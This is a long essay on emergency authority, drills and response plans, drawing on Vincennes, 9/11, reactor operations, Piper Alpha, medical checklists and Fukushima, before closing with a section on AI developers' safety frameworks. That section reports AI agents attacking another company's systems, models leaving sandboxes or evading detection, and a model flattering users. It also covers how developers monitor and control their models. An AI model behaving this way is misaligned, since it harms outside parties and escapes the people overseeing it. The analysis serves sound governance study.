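The airliner was in the air for seven minutes, and Will Rogers, the captain of the Vincennes, had less than five to decide whether to fire. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the circumstances in his review of the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats and turning hard at 30 knots. An aircraft her crew could not identify had taken off from an airfield that both the Iranian military and civil airlines used. It was flying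 straight towards the ship, and its pilots did not answer repeated warnings.

One operator picked up a military identification code and announced that the aircraft was an F-14 fighter. The code may have come from another aircraft near the airfield, because his equipment did not follow a moving target unless he adjusted it by hand. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner. When it was within 15 miles, another crew member began reporting that it was descending, as it might in an attack. It was climbing, and the ship's sensors had recorded this accurately. Rogers gave the order to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

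Crowe doubted that either mistake had changed the outcome. The crew had labelled the aircraft "unidentified assumed hostile" before anyone mentioned an F-14, and Rogers would have treated it much the same without the wrong identification. The default assumption of hostility did much of the harm, because under it even the pilots' silence counted against them. Pilots who were not listening to the right radio frequency could not correct that assumption.

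Crowe found no culpable conduct aboard Vincennes and put the main responsibility on Iran, for starting the gunfight and letting an airliner fly into it. He was a senior officer judging his own service. David Carlson, who commanded an American frigate nearby, had considered the aircraft harmless and in 1989 publicly criticised Vincennes as too aggressive. In 1992 Crowe acknowledged that the cruiser had been in Iranian waters.

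The two captains worked under broadly similar authority, but the watch aboard Stark assumed that a dangerous aircraft was harmless, while the crew aboard Vincennes assumed that a harmless one was dangerous. Telling commanders to fire sooner reduces the risk of another Stark but raises the risk of another Vincennes. Better information reduces both risks. Crowe therefore recommended that someone confirm important reports that arrive just before firing, such as one of a change in altitude, and that the main display show whether an aircraft is climbing or descending.

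### The shoot-down order of 11 September 2001

Before 11 September 2001, only the President or the Secretary of Defense could order the military to shoot down a civilian airliner. If hijackers took an aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was to ask the Pentagon for a military escort, which top Defense Department officials had to approve. Planners assumed the aircraft would be easy to find, there would be time to go through the FAA and military chains of command, and the hijackers would want to land.

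None of this held on the morning of 11 September 2001. *The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004) traces how permission to fire moved down the chain of command.

- At 10:03 United Flight 93, the last of the four hijacked aircraft, crashed in Pennsylvania after its passengers fought back.
- Between about 10:10 and 10:15, officials in the White House shelter, who did not know this, told Vice President Cheney that the aircraft was 80 miles from Washington. He authorised fighters to engage it. He later said that the President had already agreed to this by telephone, though the commission found no document from the time to confirm that earlier call.
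- At 10:14, and again at 10:19, a White House officer passed the authorisation to the Pentagon's command centre.
- At 10:31 the general commanding air defence over the continental United States had his staff send it to his regional centres as a text message. It cleared them to shoot down aircraft that did not respond.

The fighters over Washington and New York took their orders from the north-eastern centre. Its commander said he did not pass the message on because he was unsure of its ramifications. The mission commander and the senior weapons director did not know how the pilots would, or should, carry it out. The pilots' orders were to identify an aircraft's type and read its tail number, but leaders in Washington believed they had orders to shoot down hostile aircraft. At 10:39 Cheney told the Secretary of Defense that he understood the pilots had already shot down a couple.

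The authorisation had taken more than 15 minutes to reach the people who controlled the fighters, and it came with no instructions for using it. They did not know what counted as failing to respond, how many warnings a pilot should give or who would make the final decision. Since nobody had rehearsed this, withholding the message was a defensible choice. It may have prevented a second disaster, because many aircraft that posed no threat were still trying to land.

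A second group of pilots had different orders. The Secret Service, which protects the President, had asked the Air National Guard at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, for help. An agent relayed instructions by telephone from the White House to the Guard's general at Andrews. The general told pilots who took off from 10:42 onwards to fly "weapons free", which left the decision to shoot with the lead pilot. Neither the President nor the Vice President knew that these fighters were in the air.

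Later that month the Pentagon disclosed that it had given certain Air Force generals standing authority to order a shoot-down when there was no time to reach the President. The 2005 rules of engagement also apply to air defence over the United States unless the Secretary of Defense directs otherwise.

### Reactor operators and Piper Alpha

Reactor operators are a civilian example of pre-delegated authority. Under ANSI N18.7, a 1976 NRC-endorsed industry standard for running American nuclear plants, the operator at the controls has the authority and responsibility to shut the reactor down if they judge that its safety is in jeopardy. They must also shut it down if readings pass the automatic shutdown limits and the automatic system fails to act. They do not need a manager's consent, although the company may lose a large sum for each day the reactor is off.

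Restarting the reactor is harder than stopping it. One person may stop it on suspicion, but federal rules require an operator with a senior licence to be at the plant during recovery from an unplanned shutdown. Restarting also requires an explanation of what happened. These extra requirements make it safe to give many people the authority to stop the reactor.

Operators may even break their plant's licence conditions in an emergency. Section 50.54(x) of the NRC's regulations permits a reasonable departure if it is immediately needed to protect public health and safety and no adequate action within the licence is immediately apparent. Under section 50.54(y), at least a licensed senior operator must approve the departure beforehand, and one is normally on shift in the control room. The plant does not need the NRC's agreement first, but it must report the departure as soon as practical and always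 within an hour.

Suppose a licence condition forbids operators to connect two power supplies, but connecting them is the only quick way to run a cooling pump. The senior operator can approve the connection within a minute and then telephone the NRC. If a permitted backup supply is plainly available, however, the operator has to use that instead.

Three days after Vincennes shot down the airliner, managers in the North Sea faced a simpler choice, whether to stop pumping oil. On the night of 6 July 1988, leaking gas condensate exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil platform that Occidental operated. Its oil pipeline joined those of two other platforms, Claymore and Tartan. While these kept pumping, pressure in the shared pipeline helped push oil back out of Piper's broken pipework and into the fire.

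Claymore's crew knew within minutes that Piper was in serious trouble. A subordinate repeatedly urged Claymore's manager to shut down production, but the manager kept it going for about an hour while he tried to find out more and consult Occidental's staff in Aberdeen. Tartan also kept producing after its crew knew of the fire. The fire burst a high-pressure gas pipeline from Tartan at around 10:20 p.m., about twenty minutes after the first explosion, and later burst others. The disaster killed 167 people.

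Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, concluded in 1990 that the other platforms should have stopped producing oil earlier and that their managers were badly prepared for an emergency on a connected platform. British law already made each manager responsible for safety on his own installation, but this left a gap when a fire on one platform meant that the manager of another had to shut down a healthy plant and lose days of production. Stopping earlier would have cut off some of the fire's fuel and might have delayed the failure of the gas pipelines, but nobody can say how many lives it would have saved.

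Many of the men on Piper Alpha died in the accommodation block, where they had gathered to wait for instructions. The platform's manager never gave an effective order to evacuate. Most of the 61 survivors escaped on their own initiative, some by jumping into the sea.

### The Incident Command System

Authority to act alone covers the first minutes of an emergency. As it grows, other people arrive with their own authority, and they can get in one another's way. In 1970, wildfires in California killed 16 people and destroyed hundreds of buildings in 13 days. Fire services from different places had incompatible radios, used different words for the same equipment and could not agree on who was in charge. They responded by developing the Incident Command System, which the federal government made the national standard in 2004.

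Each incident has one incident commander, who sets the objectives and is responsible for the whole response. Anyone qualified can hold the post, whatever their normal rank. The first qualified person on the scene takes it, so a junior fire officer may command until someone relieves her. She delegates what she cannot do herself to the heads of up to four sections: operations, planning, logistics, and finance and administration. At a small fire that needs none of these sections, she does their work herself.

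Everyone reports to only one supervisor, and each supervisor's span of control is traditionally three to seven people, with five preferred. With five people under every supervisor, the three levels below the commander hold 5, 25 and 125 people, so the commander can direct 155 people while dealing directly with five. Each new level slows communication because messages have to pass through another step.

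A more senior officer who arrives does not take command automatically. She may leave the current commander in place, or take over after a briefing on what has happened, who is where and what the plan is, given face to face where possible. Everyone then learns who is in command and from what time. Without this step, two people may both give orders, or each may think the other is doing so.

When several agencies have legal responsibility for an incident, they can form a unified command. Suppose a train carrying chemicals derails beside a river. The fire service, the police and the environmental agency each appoint a commander. The three commanders agree on one set of objectives and one plan, and a single operations chief directs everyone's crews. Each agency keeps its legal powers, but its commander cannot send crews off on a separate plan. This works only if the commanders can agree, and it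 is slow if they first meet at the scene.

The 9/11 Commission compared the emergency responses at the Pentagon and in New York. It judged the Pentagon response mainly a success, and credited the Incident Command System and the trust that local agencies had built by working together before. In New York the police and fire departments did not co-ordinate well. The comparison is only suggestive, because the Pentagon was a far easier site, with one damaged building of a few storeys.

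Even in this system, the safety officer, who advises the incident commander, may stop any unsafe act without asking first and tell the commander afterwards.

### Conditions for safe delegation

The delegations of authority that worked all had limits. The sailor may stop flight operations, the reactor operator may shut down the reactor, and a senior operator may depart from the licence only when no compliant action is apparent. None of them can use this authority to start something new and ambitious. A clear limit also lets the person who holds the authority tell whether they are within it without calling anyone.

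Where possible, an act that people may take without asking first should be reversible. An organisation can accept many false alarms if it loses only an hour's work to each, whether that work is launching aircraft or running an AI model. If the act is irreversible, the organisation can still let many people take the steps that come before it. A navy can let any qualified watchkeeper send a radio warning or call the captain, while only a few people may decide to fire. Stark's crew would then have sent their warning before the fighter came within missile range. Aboard Vincennes, time was so short that more checks before firing would not always have been possible, so the quality of the information mattered a great deal.

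People also need to have practised using the authority. On 11 September the officers in New York State received a permission they had never exercised, and they did not trust themselves or the pilots to use it well. Practice has to cover both the decision and the handover to whoever carries it out.

Finally, the organisation has to protect someone who acts in good faith and turns out to be wrong. Whom it protects will influence which error people make. The Navy ended two officers' careers after Stark's crew failed to fire, and a year later cleared the captain who had fired by mistake. Each decision may have been fair, but a young officer who knew both cases could reasonably conclude that shooting was safer for his career. This bias does little harm when the act is a halt in flying, which officers can lift within minutes. It is dangerous when the act is firing a missile, so in that case the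 organisation also has to protect the officer who holds fire for good reasons.

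## Do plans and drills work, and when do they fail?

A single accident cannot show how the same people would have done with a different plan, or with none. To find out, researchers have to give a plan to some teams but not others and compare the results. They cannot do this during a real reactor meltdown, so the best experiments come from medicine and aviation, which have realistic simulators.

### Checklists in simulated medical crises

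Cardiac arrests and massive bleeding are common in a large hospital, but any one nurse or anaesthetist rarely sees them. In 2013 Alexander Arriaga, Atul Gawande and colleagues published a randomised trial of checklists for such crises. *Development Validation and Implementation of Customized Checklists for Safe Surgery* (Gawande, 2024) describes the trial in more detail. The researchers brought 17 teams from three Boston-area hospitals into a simulated operating room. Each team handled half of its crises, chosen at random, with checklists within reach and the other half from memory. Doctors watched the recordings and scored 47 life-saving steps as done or missed.

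Over 106 simulated crises, teams missed 23 per cent of the steps when they worked from memory and 6 per cent when they had the checklists. All 17 teams did better with the checklists, and because each team worked both ways, differences between teams cannot explain the gap. Two of the checklists covered low blood pressure and low oxygen of unknown cause, so a team could begin before it had a diagnosis, much as reactor crews do with symptom-based procedures.

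The trial had no real patients and few surgeons, and it measured completed steps, which may not translate into lives saved. The group that developed the checklists also ran the trial, although an outside doctor who did not know the hypothesis rescored some of the recordings. Some participants started with a checklist and put it down as the crisis went on.

Later trials have found both larger and smaller gains. *Medical crisis checklists in the emergency department* (Dryver, Lundager Forberg and colleagues, 2021) tested resuscitation teams during ordinary shifts in four emergency departments. In the median simulation, teams carried out 39 per cent of recommended interventions without a checklist and 86 per cent with one displayed on a screen that everyone could see. But in *Simulation-based randomized trial of medical emergency cognitive aids*, which covered 80 teams of less experienced doctors,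 the aids cut the risk of missing an essential step by only 9 percentage points, or 17 points among teams that followed the trial's instructions. Teams picked the wrong aid in 4 per cent of cases.

Checklists made almost no difference in 100 simulated emergencies at 22 Swedish primary care centres, run in the centres' own rooms with their own equipment (Dryver, Knutsson and colleagues, 2021, *Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions*). Staff with a checklist gave glucose sooner to a patient in a diabetic coma, after a median of 632 seconds instead of 756, but they were no faster at the other nine interventions. Much of the trouble was with the equipment. Staff misused adrenaline auto-injectors on 28 of 37 occasions, for example by leaving the cap on or holding the injector upside down, and a poster that says "give adrenaline" does not help with such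 mistakes.

Practice with the equipment may have helped more. After the first scenario, the instructors gave feedback and let staff try out their own equipment. The median time to give oxygen fell from 186 seconds in the first scenario to 96 in the second. Practice is the most likely explanation, but it isn't certain because the two scenarios differed and always came in the same order.

Who handles the checklist also matters. Dryver, Olsson de Capretz and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams*, cite a simulation in which teams completed every critical action only when one member had the job of reading the steps aloud. In their own planned study of real patients, they therefore gave that job to the nurse who keeps the record. Earlier evidence from real care came mostly from interviews. In one set, about crises in 69 patients, anaesthetists recalled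 that an emergency manual had led them to notice and correct an omission in 59 per cent of cases.

The lack of trials with real patients weakens the whole field. Nabecker, Nation and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive aids used in simulated resuscitation*, reviewed 29 studies, none of which involved treating a real patient. They rated the certainty of most of the evidence as very low, but still suggested that health professionals use cognitive aids, because nearly all the studies of professionals found that they followed the protocol more closely with them. They advised against the aids for untrained rescuers, because in some studies the aids made lay people's resuscitation worse. Almoite-Eeles and Foran, in *Barriers to and facilitators of using cognitive aids in perioperative emergencies*, found that professionals' use of the aids in operating rooms remains low even where they are available.

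### Practised emergencies in an unfamiliar form

In the medical trials, teams usually faced a crisis that matched one of their checklists. Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams wanted to know what happens when the match is less obvious. In a 2013 study, they put 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and gave them emergencies that airline pilots practise regularly, such as an aerodynamic stall, in which the wings lose lift.

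*How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, describes a study of 18 pilots. All 18 responded correctly when the researchers staged emergencies as trainers usually do, but they frequently struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies were presented in ways they had not met in training. Because they had already handled those emergencies correctly, a lack of flying skill alone cannot explain the errors. Geven, one of the researchers, thought the pilots had never practised recognising an emergency, because in training they always knew which one was coming.

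A predictable drill therefore helps people carry out a response faster but does little to help them notice sooner that one is needed. The study was small and covered one type of aircraft. It may also understate the problem, because pilots in a simulator expect something to go wrong.

Part of the difficulty is physical. In *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, pilots who were more severely startled by a simulated event reacted more slowly to a second task. The link did not hold when the researchers compared scenarios, probably because the scenarios also differed in workload.

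Training can narrow the gap. The Flight Safety Foundation reported a study by Gillen in which crews trained to handle the moment of startle did equally well in a high-altitude emergency and a low-altitude one. At high altitude, success depended most on identifying the problem correctly, because things tend to get worse quickly after a wrong first decision. Pilots whose simulator training is unpredictable and varied also cope better with unexpected situations afterwards. Casner advised varying the drills and sometimes taking people by surprise.

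Even varied drills cannot prepare pilots for everything that could happen in a modern cockpit, according to a study for the UK Civil Aviation Authority. Airlines have responded by teaching more general skills, such as dividing up the work, alongside set responses to specific faults.

### How regulators grade a nuclear exercise

At least every two years, each American nuclear plant holds an emergency exercise with the surrounding state and local authorities. Participants know the date but not the scenario. Exercise controllers give them simulated readings, and they must classify the emergency, notify the authorities, open the emergency centres and recommend protective actions as they would in a real emergency.

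The NRC turns the most important decisions into a score:

*score = decisions both correct and on time ÷ all opportunities to make one*

A nuclear plant's score is the percentage of emergency classifications, notifications and recommendations to protect the public that its crews got right in drills and real events over the previous two years. Crews have 15 minutes to declare the emergency class, so a correct declaration after 16 minutes counts as a failure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) increases its oversight if the score falls below 90 per cent, and increases it further below 70 per cent. A plant that got 37 out of 40 decisions right would score 92.5 per cent, but with 35 right it would score 87.5 per cent and face more oversight.

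The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) grades the authorities outside the plant. If evaluators see a failure serious enough to cast doubt on whether officials could protect the public, the officials must correct it and show the fix within 120 days. They can usually leave less serious faults until the next exercise.

NRC inspectors also watch the plant's critique of its own exercise. If the crew made a serious mistake and the plant's evaluators missed it, the inspectors can record the miss as a separate failure. This gives managers a reason to look for errors. The plant must also vary its scenarios over an eight-year cycle, and include an armed attack and an event with little or no release of radiation. If every exercise ended in a General Emergency, the players would learn to expect one, as the 747 pilots expected their stall.

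A tabletop exercise costs much less. A dozen people can spend a morning talking through a scenario and discover that two of them each expect to give the evacuation order, or that nobody has a night-time phone number for the county sheriff. But they will not find out how long a valve takes to open, or whether the people who have to open it know how. In a tabletop exercise, the Swedish nurses and doctors would presumably have said that they would use the auto-injector, and it took a drill to show that most of them could not.

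A full drill occupies hundreds of people, so organisations rarely hold one. When they do, participants face only the problems the planners thought of.

### Fukushima: a plan that needed electricity

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the grid. The three reactors that were running shut down automatically, and diesel generators started powering the cooling. Less than an hour later a tsunami flooded the site and knocked out AC power at reactors 1 to 4. Reactors 1 and 2 also lost battery power, which cut off the lights and instruments in their control room.

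The emergency procedures at Fukushima Daiichi relied on operators being able to read instruments and work valves from the control room. Japanese safety guidelines did not require designers to plan for a long loss of all alternating current, on the assumption that the grid or a generator would soon be restored. When the plant lost power, workers took batteries out of cars to get a few gauges working.

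Reactor 1 had a cooling device that needed no pumps, but its valves had closed when the power failed. The operators could not see this, and a government investigation found that no one on shift had ever run the device. Managers elsewhere on the site believed for hours that the device was cooling the reactor, while the fuel was melting.

Arguments over authority made the response slower and more confused. The plan relied on a coordination centre about five kilometres away, where government and company officials would meet, but the earthquake had damaged the centre's communications, and the building had no filters against radiation. Decision-making gradually moved to the Prime Minister's office in Tokyo. During the first night the company and the government agreed to vent steam from reactor 1 to lower the pressure. By morning nobody had done it, because workers had to open the valves by hand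 in a dark and radioactive building, and the company was waiting for word that people nearby had left. Ministers suspected the company of stalling and issued a legal order. The pressure fell only in the afternoon, about an hour before a hydrogen explosion blew the top off the building.

That evening the plant's superintendent, Masao Yoshida, began pumping seawater into the reactor. A company executive at the Prime Minister's office telephoned and told him to stop, because politicians were still discussing it. Yoshida was the person best placed to decide, but he had to deceive his superiors to continue. He quietly told his staff to keep pumping, then announced a halt over the video link to headquarters.

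At Fukushima Daini, a sister plant about 12 kilometres to the south, the same tsunami disabled most of the cooling pumps. Workers laid some nine kilometres of heavy cable by hand in about a day, and no fuel melted. They improvised well, but they could also see what their reactors were doing because one power line to the site had survived. The comparison is better evidence of the value of working instruments than of either crew's ability.

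American plants have since bought portable pumps and generators that staff can connect after a loss of power. As with symptom-based procedures, staff can use them without knowing the cause.

### Flight 1549: a checklist too long for the time left

On 15 January 2009 an Airbus A320 with 155 people aboard left LaGuardia airport in New York. At about 2,800 feet it hit a flock of geese, and both engines lost almost all thrust. About three and a half minutes later the captain, Chesley Sullenberger, landed the plane on the Hudson River, and everyone survived.

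When US Airways Flight 1549 lost thrust in both engines at low altitude in 2009, the first officer, Jeffrey Skiles, immediately started the airline's checklist for that failure. The checklist was three pages long and designed for a failure above 20,000 feet, where a crew would have many minutes to glide and try to restart the engines. Skiles completed about a third of it and never reached the part on landing in water. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated, recommended a checklist for the same failure at low altitude.

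So the trigger was right and the pilots acted within seconds, but the planned actions took longer than the time available. Sullenberger dealt with this partly by starting the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, well before the checklist called for it. This kept the aircraft's electrical systems and flight controls working normally.

The investigators also had pilots fly the same emergency in a simulator. Some who turned back to an airport immediately after the bird strike managed to land there. One pilot waited 35 seconds before turning, to allow for the time a real crew would need to understand what had happened, and did not reach the runway.

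Practice still helped a great deal. Sullenberger took over the controls with a standard phrase, Skiles turned to the checklist without discussion, and the cabin crew got the passengers out of a sinking aircraft. They had all rehearsed this division of labour, though not for this particular emergency. The board also credited luck, including good visibility and nearby ferries.

### Hawaii: no way to take it back

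On 13 January 2018, a missile drill in Hawaii led to a false public alert. The night supervisor at the state's emergency management agency ran an unannounced exercise for the morning shift. He played a recording that began and ended with the word "exercise" but also contained the sentence "this is not a drill". One officer heard only that sentence. At 8:07 a.m. he sent a real warning to phones, televisions and radios across the state, telling people to take shelter at once from an incoming ballistic missile.

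The agency knew about the mistake almost immediately and by 8:10 had told the Honolulu police that there was no missile. At 8:12 staff cancelled the alert, which stopped it from reaching more phones but did not tell people who had already received it that it was false. Some were hiding in bathtubs or saying goodbye to their families. A correction went out on social media at 8:20. The governor had learned the truth by 8:09 but did not post it until 8:24 because he did not know his Twitter password. A correction did not reach phones by the same route as the warning until 8:45.

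Detecting the false alarm took about three minutes, and the rest of the response took another 35. One officer could send the warning from a template with a few clicks, and staff had practised this many times. They had never practised withdrawing a warning, and there was no template or agreed procedure for a false alarm, so they had to work out what kind of message to use, consult FEMA and write the text.

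Afterwards, the agency required two people to send an alert and prepared a correction in advance. A surprise drill had caused the incident, so following Casner's advice carries a risk. People running such drills have to keep participants from reaching the live system, or at least make sure that a confused person cannot send anything alone.

### The dispute over complex systems

After each of these failures, somebody fixed the particular fault. The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that in some technologies such fixes would never be enough. His argument in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after studying Three Mile Island, rests on two properties of a system.

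The first property is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see at the time. A plant with 100 components has 4,950 possible pairs of failures and 161,700 possible sets of three. Most are harmless, but no planner can check them all, and an accident may come from one that looked trivial. The other property is tight coupling, which means that events follow one another quickly, with little slack and few chances to pause or make substitutions. Workers on an assembly line can set a faulty part aside, but a reactor keeps producing heat while its operators deal with a fault.

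Perrow argued that complex systems need people on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise, while tightly coupled systems need central control and drilled, unquestioning responses. An organisation that needs both approaches cannot fully adopt either. Extra safety devices do not solve the problem, because each adds parts that can interact, as the misleading indicator light at Three Mile Island did. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare. He concluded that society should give up nuclear weapons and nuclear power.

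High-reliability researchers started from the opposite observation, that some complex, tightly coupled organisations had very few accidents. *High-reliability organizations invest in resilience* (Dekker, Zimmermann and Woods, 2022) lists what Roberts saw such organisations do. They managed complexity by training continuously, keeping functions separate and giving people direct sources of information. They managed tight coupling through redundancy, a clear hierarchy and bargaining between units. The shift of authority from rank to expertise in busy periods also partly answers Perrow's dilemma, since it lets one organisation be centralised at some times and decentralised at others.

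The political scientist Scott Sagan turned these positions into rival theories. According to Bourrier, the debate grew after he labelled the Berkeley group's view optimistic and Perrow's pessimistic. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan tested both theories on the American nuclear arsenal and found a long series of close calls in the archives. The arsenal had seemed to support the optimistic theory because there had never been an accidental nuclear detonation or an accidental war.

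On 28 October 1962, near the end of the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. Somebody had been running a test tape that simulated such an attack when a satellite appeared over the horizon, and the operators mistook the combination for a real missile. Both the radar and the test were meant to make the country safer, but together they produced a false alarm. Sagan also found that the organisations learned less from such events than the optimists expected, because units had reasons to play down their own mistakes.

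Sagan read the close calls as showing how much had depended on luck, but a defender of the system can answer that other checks caught the error every time, which is what redundancy is for. Which reading is right depends on whether those checks were independent of one another. If they were, each close call shows that the system works, but if a single set of circumstances could have defeated them all, the record is mostly good fortune. Historians can establish what happened on each occasion, but not how close the check that caught the error came to failing.

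Lee Clarke, another sociologist, doubted that some plans were meant to work. In *Mission Improbable* (1999) he described "fantasy documents", plans for disasters that nobody knows how to control. Such plans serve to persuade regulators and the public that somebody does know. One of his examples is the oil industry's plan for a large spill in Prince William Sound, Alaska. When the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground there in March 1989, equipment should have reached the scene within five hours under the plan. The barge meant to carry it was out of service, and the equipment took more than twelve hours to arrive. Clarke argued that the planners had treated a huge spill as a larger version of the small ones they had handled, although nobody had ever recovered most of the oil from a huge one.

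It is hard to prove that a plan was written for show, because a sincere but bad plan looks the same on paper. It helps to ask when people last carried out the plan at close to full scale, what they failed to do, and what the organisation bought or changed as a result. If no exercise has exposed embarrassing failures, the plan has probably not had a hard test.

High-reliability researchers did not claim that accidents could be eliminated, and they put less weight on written plans than their dispute with Perrow and Sagan suggests. The people they observed kept expecting to be surprised and, according to Dekker and colleagues, saw past success as a poor guarantee of future safety. This attitude is close to what Perrow and Sagan would advise.

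Their evidence cannot show that these habits cause safety, because most of the researchers chose organisations they already believed to be reliable, as Roberts conceded. Todd La Porte warned in 1996 that the traits his group had found might be necessary but not sufficient, and that other organisations could not simply copy them.

A better test would compare many similar organisations, some with well-rehearsed plans and others without, over enough serious accidents to detect any difference. American nuclear plants come closest to allowing this comparison, because the NRC scores them all by the same rules. But they have so few serious emergencies that nobody can tell whether a plant that scores 98 per cent in its exercises would handle a core meltdown better than one that scores 91 per cent.

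## What response plans do AI developers have?

No regulator scores AI developers' exercises the way the NRC scores nuclear plants'. Outsiders know the developers' plans mainly from documents the companies publish and their answers to surveys. Companies use the best-known documents much more to decide when a new model needs stronger protection than to decide what to do once a model has done something wrong.

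### Frameworks that start from what a model can do

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies agreed to publish policies for managing the most severe risks of their models. By December 2025 twelve companies had done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

In most of the policies, the company lists dangerous things that a model might become able to do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. It tests new models for these abilities and adds safeguards or holds back the release if a model crosses a threshold. The table covers five companies' policies as METR compared them in December 2025.

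| Company and policy | Trigger | Action | Does the policy treat models that escape control as a threat of their own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Safeguards before release at High, and during development as well at Critical | No |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | Thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research | The stronger safeguards set for that threshold | No |
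| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | "Critical capability levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment | Measures to reduce the risk, such as monitoring the model's reasoning | Yes |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | Scores on tests for malicious use and loss of control | Procedures that xAI "may utilize" | Yes |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | A model would uniquely enable a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack | Stop development if Meta cannot reduce the risk | No |

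Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, and in doing so dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

All five triggers depend on a model's abilities, not on incidents. A model can be very good at breaking into computers and never do so without permission, while a weaker model may leave its sandbox. The company can't use a capability threshold to decide whom to call or what to switch off when that happens. The thresholds are most like a nuclear plant's operating licence, which sets the conditions for running the reactor and is separate from the plant's emergency plan.

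The thresholds are also hard to check. OpenAI's highest level for cyberattacks covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. There is no instrument reading for this, as there is for a reactor leak of 25 gallons a minute. After OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems in July 2026, two watchdog groups thought the models involved had already reached this level, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project called this "a plain reading" of the text. OpenAI does allow itself to err on the side of caution, and has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule this out, much as a nuclear plant's director assumes the worst about a release of unknown length.

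The decision process in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also suits choices that can wait. A group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the result. A company can reasonably take a week over this before a release, but not while an agent is copying passwords.

Google DeepMind's first framework, published in 2024, mentioned a "response plan", but the company intended to write it only after a model had passed the warning tests, which saves little decision time. The later version goes further on misalignment than the other four policies in the table. Once a model can reason well enough to undermine human control, Google DeepMind would have an automated monitor read the model's written reasoning. If a model can do such reasoning in ways no monitor can follow, the company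 says further measures are a matter for research, so it has set a trigger but no action for that case. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, called this an early sketch of a plan and found no public plan for controlling such models at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta or xAI.

### OpenAI's incident response plan

OpenAI has an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. It keeps the full text private but summarises the plan in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet new laws in California and the European Union.

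At OpenAI, an alarm can come from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff then follow set procedures to decide whether the event counts as a safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. Response teams investigate the incident and, if necessary, contain it. Afterwards the company addresses the root cause, considers whether it has to report the incident to the authorities, and may write a review of lessons learned. A separate plan covers ordinary cybersecurity incidents.

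This has the outline of a response plan agreed in advance, but OpenAI does not publish the conditions that start a response, the number of severity levels or the action for each level. It names no incident commander, sets no time limit for containment, and mentions neither drills nor a rule for standing down. OpenAI has some reason for discretion, because an attacker who knew exactly how it monitors its systems could try to avoid detection. But an attacker would gain little from knowing which role is in command at night or how often staff practise.

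The framework is also clearer about released models than about unreleased ones. OpenAI applies its risk assessment to models it has deployed outside the company, and "in some cases" to internal ones that might get round human oversight. OpenAI defines loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This includes a model acting on its own in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The framework divides this risk into three tiers, but describes most of them as exploratory. The tiers again measure ability. In the second, for example, a model could reliably evade detection in a variety of tests, whether or not it had ever tried to do so outside them.

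OpenAI had earlier given further details in its answers to a Future of Life Institute survey, published in *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). It described thresholds for escalating a problem, people assigned to lead a response, and on-call rotations across the company. It also said that it could withdraw a model worldwide, and had done so when an update made GPT-4o flatter users too much. That withdrawal, from a live product, is better evidence than a promise. It does not show how quickly OpenAI could have stopped an agent inside its own network, where staff would have had to find every running copy and cancel its passwords.

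Under a more specific rule that has since become public, responders must pause suspicious agent activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

### Commitments and permissions

xAI lists emergency steps it might take against an imminent threat, including cutting off users' accounts and shutting down a system, but it does not promise to take them. It qualifies them with "may" and "if we determine it is warranted".

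Suppose one company writes, "If a model attacks an outside system, the duty engineer will shut it down," and another writes, "If a model attacks an outside system, we may shut it down if we determine it is warranted." The duty engineer at the first company knows what to do, and an outsider can later check whether she did it. At the second company, someone still has to make the whole decision during the attack. The second company could let the model run for three days without breaking its rule, because the rule permits a shutdown but never requires one.

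One argument for the softer wording is that developers cannot foresee every incident, and a rigid rule could make them switch off a system that a hospital relies on. The navy and the nuclear industry handle the same problem by setting a default response and stating who may depart from it, such as the senior operator at a reactor.

xAI is not unusual in this. Google DeepMind only "aims" to tell governments about a model that poses an unmitigated risk to public safety, and only where doing so would help with safety. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined all twelve published policies and found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for major steps like pausing development. They also found it unclear who makes the final decision or can veto it.

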